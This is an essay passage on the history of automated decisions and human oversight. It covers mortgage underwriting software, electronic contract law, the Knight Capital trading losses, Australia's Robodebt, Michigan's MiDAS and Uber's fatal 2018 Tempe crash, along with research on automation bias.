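Freddie Mac's program changed which loans lenders made. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the effect by comparing its early adopters with those of Desktop Underwriter, whose first versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines. Both groups of lenders had automated underwriting, but only those using Freddie Mac's program had adopted new statistical rules. The comparison is more convincing because lenders usually picked the system of the company they already sold loans to, so their choice probably had little to do with local borrowers or house prices.

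Lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high multiples of income by about 10%. One reported change was a looser limit on the share of income that could go to debt payments. A 1996 account that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite describes cases in which the program accepted borrowers whose payments would take as much as 72% of their income. House prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years in ZIP codes where these lenders' market share was one standard deviation higher. Automated underwriting brought a more modest gain in speed, cutting the average time from application to closing by about four days.

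House prices in different places also began to move more closely together because many lenders now applied the same rules. When underwriters worked by hand, a bad habit at one lender mostly hurt that lender, but a change to Loan Prospector's rules affected every lender that relied on it. An underwriter who followed the program's "accept" could not see the combined effect across lenders.

By 2023 Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems underwrote about two-thirds of new American mortgages. Evidence from car lending suggests that software can underwrite well. In a randomised experiment, described in *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people, and had default rates 6.8% lower. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage must have come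 from the riskier or more complicated ones. Lenders in the 1990s had assumed the opposite and given the easy approvals to software and the hard cases to people. If the result holds for mortgages too, the case for sending hard applications to a human underwriter depends more on her ability to hear an explanation and give reasons than on her skill at predicting defaults.

### Decisions inside the flow of work

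In *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005), the management researchers Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris thought the decision support tools of the 1970s had failed to catch on partly because companies had not connected them to the software that ran the business. A manager used one program to help make a decision, then carried it out with a separate program or without a computer. The tools also generally needed a skilled user.

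With the newer systems, according to the summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, companies typically built the decision into the normal flow of work, so nobody had to identify a problem or start an analysis. Airlines, for example, let software set fares according to how many seats were left and the hour or day of purchase. In Simon's terms, the software took over the intelligence phase as well as the choice, and then carried out the choice by quoting the fare.

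At American Express and Countrywide, people still handled the cases that the program could not settle. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had expected something similar in 1960, when he wrote that people would handle very unlikely situations "when such situations do actually arise" (quoted in Power, Heavin and Keenan, 2019, *Decision Systems Redux*), though the exceptions at these companies were less unusual. If the program also decides which cases are exceptions, no person sees a case that it wrongly treats as ordinary.

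### Contracts that nobody reads

Automation also posed a problem for contract law, which is traditionally based on agreement between people. If two companies' computers exchange an order and an acceptance overnight, nobody at either company has agreed to that sale. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws addressed this in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states to enact.

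The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the programs' actions or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract, for instance when a customer clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase.

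The drafters' comments give the example of a car manufacturer and its supplier. Under certain conditions, the manufacturer's computer orders parts from the supplier. If the order falls within limits that the supplier has programmed, the supplier's computer confirms it and processes the shipment. Neither company can later escape the contract by pointing out that no human intended it. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and using it. They compare the program to any other tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

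Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, follows the model text almost word for word.

The drafters also dealt with mistakes. Suppose a customer types 10 instead of 1 when ordering a book online. She could correct herself when talking to a shop assistant, but a program may ship the books before she notices. She can cancel if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided she reports it promptly, follows the seller's instructions for the books and has not benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms of sale. It can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen, and the drafters say they meant the rule to encourage such safeguards. They mostly left mistakes by the seller's program,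 such as quoting $2 for a $200 book, to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

The act's rule is a legal version of the reply that a person answers for whatever the computer does. It is narrower than it sounds, because the act counts corporations and government agencies as persons. The company that uses the program owes the money or the goods, but the act does not require anyone at the company to explain the decision. The act covers only the legal effect of automated purchasing, not whether companies should adopt it.

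The comparison with a tool rests on the assumption that a program can act only within its preset instructions. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, thought it conceivable that later programs would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions. It left the courts to adapt the act's definition of an electronic agent if that happened. Lawyers still begin with this act when they discuss today's AI agents.

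### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Share trades are harder to undo than a purchase of books, and by 2012 they happened far too quickly for anyone to approve each order, the situation Wiener had warned about in 1960. Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

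The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, settled its case against the firm in an order titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). According to the SEC, the trouble began in a program that routed orders to the market. The router divided each "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. It had to keep count of the shares it had bought so that it would stop at 1,000.

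One part of the router's code, Power Peg, had a counter that tracked how many shares it had traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if reactivated, regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

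In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a setting in each order that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would now switch on the new code instead. The firm installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one, where the flag would still switch on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

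The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight employees. Its 97 emails named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When the orders began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth responded to parent orders carrying the flag by sending out child orders in rapid sequence without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, whereas a clerk approving one trade a second without sleeping would have needed about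 46 days to approve them all.

Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where these came from. The technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, so more incoming orders activated it and the problem grew worse. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it did not own and would have to buy.

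Knight did have safeguards. The table lists those that might have helped and the reasons the SEC gives for their failure.

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders before they reached the router | The error arose inside the router, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered |
| A cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price | It did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened |
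| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares accumulated | Nothing connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it blocked no orders |
| A program that displayed the firm's positions | It relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy |

The display came closest to human supervision. Someone watching it saw that something was wrong, but the display could not stop an order, and Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for its router.

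### The market access rule

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and most of which had applied since July 2011. The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. It requires them to have a set of controls around the software, but does not require a person to approve each order.

Some of the controls must work before an order reaches the market. The broker must set limits in advance on its own exposure and each customer's, and its systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed those limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight's display of its positions did not meet this requirement because it showed trades only after they had taken place.

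The broker must also manage the financial controls itself and cannot simply rely on customers who direct their own trading under its identification to limit their own orders. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC says one purpose of these requirements is to make senior managers responsible for checking that the controls work.

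In March 2012, less than five months before the losses, Knight's chief executive signed a certification that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The rule required him to certify that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error that he had not noticed. Before signing, he had received a report containing certifications from eight senior employees, with a similar error. All of them believed that the firm was complying.

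Their belief was wrong because the reviews behind it had been weak. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used weekend test data to produce real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders for different reasons.

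Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls and certifications were adequate.

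### Answering for the controls

The rule changes what a person has to answer for. An underwriter who approves each of a bank's loans can explain each one. Nobody could explain why Knight bought a particular hundred shares at 9:41, except by saying that Power Peg had lost its counter. But people could explain why nobody had checked the eighth server, and why the account's $2 million limit did not block any orders. Employees had made those choices days, months or years earlier. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the losses. Such duties are realistic even when the software is much faster than the people who run it, because people can carry them out before it starts.

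Certifications can also become mere paperwork. A chief executive who signs one without noticing that it is wrongly worded is much like the clerk who approves two hundred refund decisions unread. The regulator knew whom to question because Knight's chief executive had signed, but his signature did not make the router any safer. Knight's trading loss was more than 38 times its $12 million settlement with the regulator. The loss was therefore the much heavier punishment, and a broker would escape it if its faulty software happened to make money or lost only other people's.

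Controls on orders also catch only certain mistakes, such as an order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate. They will let through a foolish trade of normal size, just as a cap on refunds would let through a mistaken refusal to refund an $80 lamp. Nor do limits at one firm show the effect of many firms using the same software. Each mortgage lender could have kept good controls over its own loans while Loan Prospector's rules pushed up house prices across the country.

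Under the market access rule, the broker answers to the SEC, but Knight's trades affected many other people. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, and some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. The rule did not require Knight to explain the loss to someone who bought one of those stocks at an inflated price that morning.

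## Automated decisions about benefits and debts, 2013 to 2023

A government agency that demands money from someone must justify the demand to that person. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia and Michigan let software decide who owed money. The software compared two sets of income records and treated many mismatches as money owed. Australia later repaid about 381,000 people, and Michigan reversed about 44,000 findings of fraud.

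### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Centrelink, the benefits service of Australia's Department of Human Services, adjusted unemployment and student payments every two weeks according to what the recipient had earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records gave only the total an employer had paid someone over a period, which could be a whole financial year, from July to June.

The scheme the public came to call Robodebt compared these records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described the method in its report's overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which officials called income averaging. It then calculated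 the benefit she would have been due if she had earned that average each fortnight, and billed her for the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight, or A$15,600 in total, working in a café from July to December, and claims no benefits. In January she leaves to study, and until June she receives a benefit of A$700 a fortnight. She truthfully reports that she has no wages. Her employer's tax record shows A$15,600 for the financial year but not the date she left, so the software divides the total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and attributes A$600 in wages to each.

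The department's successor, Services Australia, describes a recent version of the income test, under which a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit. The payment then falls by 50 cents for each dollar between A$150 and A$256, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The thresholds were different in the Robodebt years, but these illustrate the method. With these thresholds, the woman's earnings of A$600 should have reduced her benefit by A$259.40 (A$53 plus A$206.40).

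| Period | Her real wages per fortnight | Wages the software assumed | Benefit she received | Benefit the software allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December | A$1,200 | A$600 | none | none claimed |
| January to June | A$0 | A$600 | A$700 | A$440.60 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$3,372.20 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The scheme often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$3,709.42.

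Her case resembles that of Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme. Amato had worked full time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study. Such cases were common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had fortnights when their income differed from their own average by over A$200.

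Averaging sometimes worked in the recipient's favour. The department could not say how often, because it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

### The checks that disappeared

Australia matched tax and benefit records long before Robodebt, but it used the results as leads for staff to follow up. Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigates complaints about federal agencies, described the process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He reported that the matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed riskiest. A compliance officer read the person's file and contacted them to check for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer could use legal powers to get wage details from the person's employer.

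Robodebt dropped these steps in most cases. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews, roughly 39 times the earlier number, and the savings it had promised depended on keeping staff out of the reviews. It left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" once the online system was running (quoted in Murray, Cheong and Paterson, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023).

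These changes also moved the burden of proof from the department to the person, who now needed evidence that she had not been overpaid. She might have to produce payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. The department could have demanded the records from employers or banks, but its customers had no such power.

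Many people never had a real chance to reply. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, and some people first heard of the debt from a debt collector. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had such debts, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

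People who replied could also be billed for debts they did not owe. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who confirmed his income online because the yearly figure was correct. Nobody had warned him that the software would spread it across the year, and he received a bill for A$3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more details of his earnings, the department reduced the debt to zero.

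### Who knew and who answered

The royal commission found that officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required benefits to be based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legal changes it needed.

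Within weeks, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and falsely said the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed enough to make it lawful.

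The warnings continued after the launch. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to correct those cases and keep averaging in others. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to settle Amato's case. The Federal Court then declared that averaged tax data could not establish that a debt existed.

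In 2020 the government agreed to write off A$1.751 billion in debts and refund the A$746 million that about 381,000 people had already paid. Murray and colleagues put the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a first settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026.

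The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a federal watchdog, which published its findings in March 2026. The NACC found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, as Canberra Daily reports in *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence for a criminal case, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

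Both corruption findings concern what officials told other people about the scheme, and neither depends on who was to blame for a particular bill. Anyone could follow the software's workings with a pocket calculator, and people had made the decision that mattered, to treat an average as proof. Identifying those people required a royal commission with the power to demand documents and question witnesses.

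### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began running new claims through a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS accused people of fraud. Fraud is a more serious charge than overpayment because it involves an intention to deceive, which wage records do not show.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how MiDAS worked. The system searched for differences between what workers and their employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly, here over the weeks of a quarter, so that a person appeared to have had wages in weeks when she was out of work. It then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could find her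 guilty of fraud by default. Many people missed the questionnaire because it was in an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a serious problem with importing data into MiDAS, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed to judge their cases, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a government lawyer told a court the state had also run the software on old claims, searching for fraud going back another six years.

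Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. State officials later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, did not involve fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% figure is often quoted as the error rate of MiDAS, but it covers only the cases in this first review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 more, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By August it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. It reversed about 44,000, or 70%, and was refunding US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent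 of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

The courts took much longer to decide whether the state owed more than refunds. One federal suit ended in early 2017 with an agreement about the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's procedures. Among other things, the agency said it would keep delaying collection while a person appealed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

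A separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in the state courts in 2015. The state argued that the claimants had sued too late, and an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the date the state took a claimant's money, not the date of the fraud notice, which revived the case for those who had sued in time. In 2022 it ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure. That October, Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million, nine years after MiDAS started.

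### Putting a person back in the loop

Requiring a person to approve each decision, as reformers often propose after failures like these, would not by itself have made Robodebt lawful. From July 2015, while the online system was still being built, Australian staff applied the same method by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. If a recipient did not respond, staff could raise a debt from the employer's figure. Such a debt would have been just as unlawful as an automated one, although it would have complied with a rule that forbids computers to make the decision.

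Compliance officers did make some difference. Glenn notes that everyone who responded during this period spoke to one, who could listen to an explanation and help enter the right figures. But an officer could correct a fortnight's earnings only if she had been told about them, and she had no authority to abandon averaging.

Review can also be nominal, with a person formally approving the machine's output but rarely examining or changing it. One of Glenn's cases shows how hard it is for the person affected to know which kind of review took place. The online system calculated that Ms D, a casual worker with three employers, owed A$2,203.24, and she asked for a reassessment. By her account, the department texted her at 2 a.m. the next day that it had reviewed and upheld the decision. She took her payslips to an office and asked again, and a specialist cut the debt to A$332.21.

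In another case, a person checked but still got it wrong. Ms H had left a job in November 2010, but the tax record covered the whole financial year. Although she supplied bank statements and her employment contract, a compliance officer decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded A$5,874.53. The department later accepted that the officer was wrong and cancelled the debt.

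Glenn does not explain why the officer preferred the record on the screen, but psychologists have studied the general tendency since the 1990s. They call it automation bias, the habit of following a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain readings. Half also had a computer aid that signalled when to respond. The researchers explained that the aid was very reliable but could fail, whereas the gauges were always right.

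On six occasions the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could see the gauges and knew that the gauges were better evidence.

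Doctors trained to use AI still scored lower on diagnosis when its advice was flawed, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to assess its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from an AI model available. For half of the doctors the advice was sound throughout, and for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

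Conditions at work can make the bias worse. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021), a paper on software that supports decisions inside organisations, points out that the employees who use such systems seldom have a say in whether to introduce them. Managers expect them to decide faster and to check suggestions they may only partly understand, yet still hold them responsible for the outcome. The paper argues that someone can reasonably bear responsibility only if she has the knowledge to question the system. If a reviewer lacks that knowledge, the organisation has someone to blame, but the review does very little for the applicant. Users who must answer repeated approval prompts from an AI agent can end up in a similar position.

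### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 government policies. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some required that officials be free to override it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

He found two flaws in the policies. They assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. As a result, the policies also do harm by making it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system, since officials can answer any objection to the software by pointing out that a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line employee who approved the output, while the senior people who bought the system and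 the company that built it escape attention.

An agency can also avoid rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions by adding a clerk who clicks "approve". Some lawmakers and courts have since tried to close this gap by making the rules depend on whether the reviewer had real power to change the result.

Green instead wants the agency to have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for software and that any human oversight it proposes has worked in tests. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Robodebt would have struggled to meet these requirements, because the department launched it nationally without properly evaluating the pilot and had not tested the screens with the people who would have to use them.

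### When review helps

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where county staff answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores, and the staff did not know which ones.

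Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Staff were more likely to go against the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when this required a supervisor's permission. Their decisions followed the scores more closely after the program was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. Because the decisions had real consequences, the study is better evidence of what officials do than a flight simulator experiment. However, it covered only one office, and a decision that departs from a faulty score is not necessarily right for the child.

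The hotline staff had several advantages over a clerk approving debts. They had spoken to the person making the report and could learn things that were not in the program's data. They had made the same kind of decision before the program existed, so they could compare the score with their own judgement, and they were able to act on that judgement. Australia's compliance officers were in much the same position before 2015, when they had a file, a telephone and the power to demand wage records.

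Experiments on people working with software support the same conclusion. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, a review of how organisations use algorithms in decisions, reports that a person with a computer aid usually does no better than whichever of the two is better alone. People who know little about the task can even do worse with an aid than the software would by itself. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

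A reviewer is therefore worth having if she has information the software lacks, has time to use it and can change the outcome. Meeting these conditions costs money, and doing so had limited the department to about 20,000 investigations a year before Robodebt. The department adopted the new system largely to escape that limit. An agency that wants a person to review each of hundreds of thousands of decisions carefully has to hire enough people to do it.

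The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. It did not ask for a person to approve each decision. Its proposals are close to Green's, since they emphasize checking the whole system more than checking each case.

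An expert who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have spotted the problem quickly. Yet when the Ombudsman, Glenn, examined the scheme's rules in early 2017, his report concluded that its debts were accurate, given the information the department had. Ministers and officials then cited the report for more than two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Department of Social Services had at first given the Ombudsman only a newer legal opinion that supported averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, it handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The royal commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to make sure their staff do their best to help with any Ombudsman investigation.

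## Self-driving cars and medical software that acts alone, 2018 to 2026

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only two or three seconds to react, whereas an officer reviewing a benefit debt can put the file aside and phone an employer. The software steers and brakes while the supervisor watches for its mistakes. If the car hits someone, the supervisor is the obvious person to blame, although engineers and managers may have had more influence over what happened.

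### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

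| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car was travelling at 44 mph; Vasquez had just looked down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, switching several times | No change |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane | No change |
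| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | It was too late to steer around her, and the software held back from braking |
| About 1 | No change | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | No change | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turned the wheel; the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

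The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently recognised a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

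Uber had deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false detections would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard again and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded. Afterwards the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. In Tempe, the car covered about 60 feet during the one-second wait.

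The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre restaged the crash with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed sharply.

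Vasquez was not watching the road. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone (Newsday, 2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

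### What the safety board said about Uber

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona, which did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars.

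Uber had reason to expect both the pedestrian and the distracted driver. It trained its drivers with motorised dummies that imitated people crossing mid-road, and drivers said they routinely encountered such pedestrians. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Yet it rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its drivers, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

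In the autumn of 2017, the company had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, but could also notice a hazard or a colleague looking at her phone. The NTSB cited decades of research on automation complacency, which is related to automation bias. People with automation complacency stop paying close attention to a machine because it seldom fails. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at this kind of monitoring.

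After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and stopped discarding an object's earlier positions. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit Herzberg. Although Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, she had no way to make any of these changes.

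### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", without giving reasons. She returned the case for a decision about Vasquez, whom prosecutors later charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that her lawyer blamed Uber for sending her out without a second employee and told the judge that a crash had been inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

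Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). It had also explained its design and staffing in detail to the NTSB, which could not impose consequences. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Arizona's governor did impose a consequence by suspending Uber's tests eight days after the crash, long before investigators had worked out what went wrong.

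### The moral crumple zone

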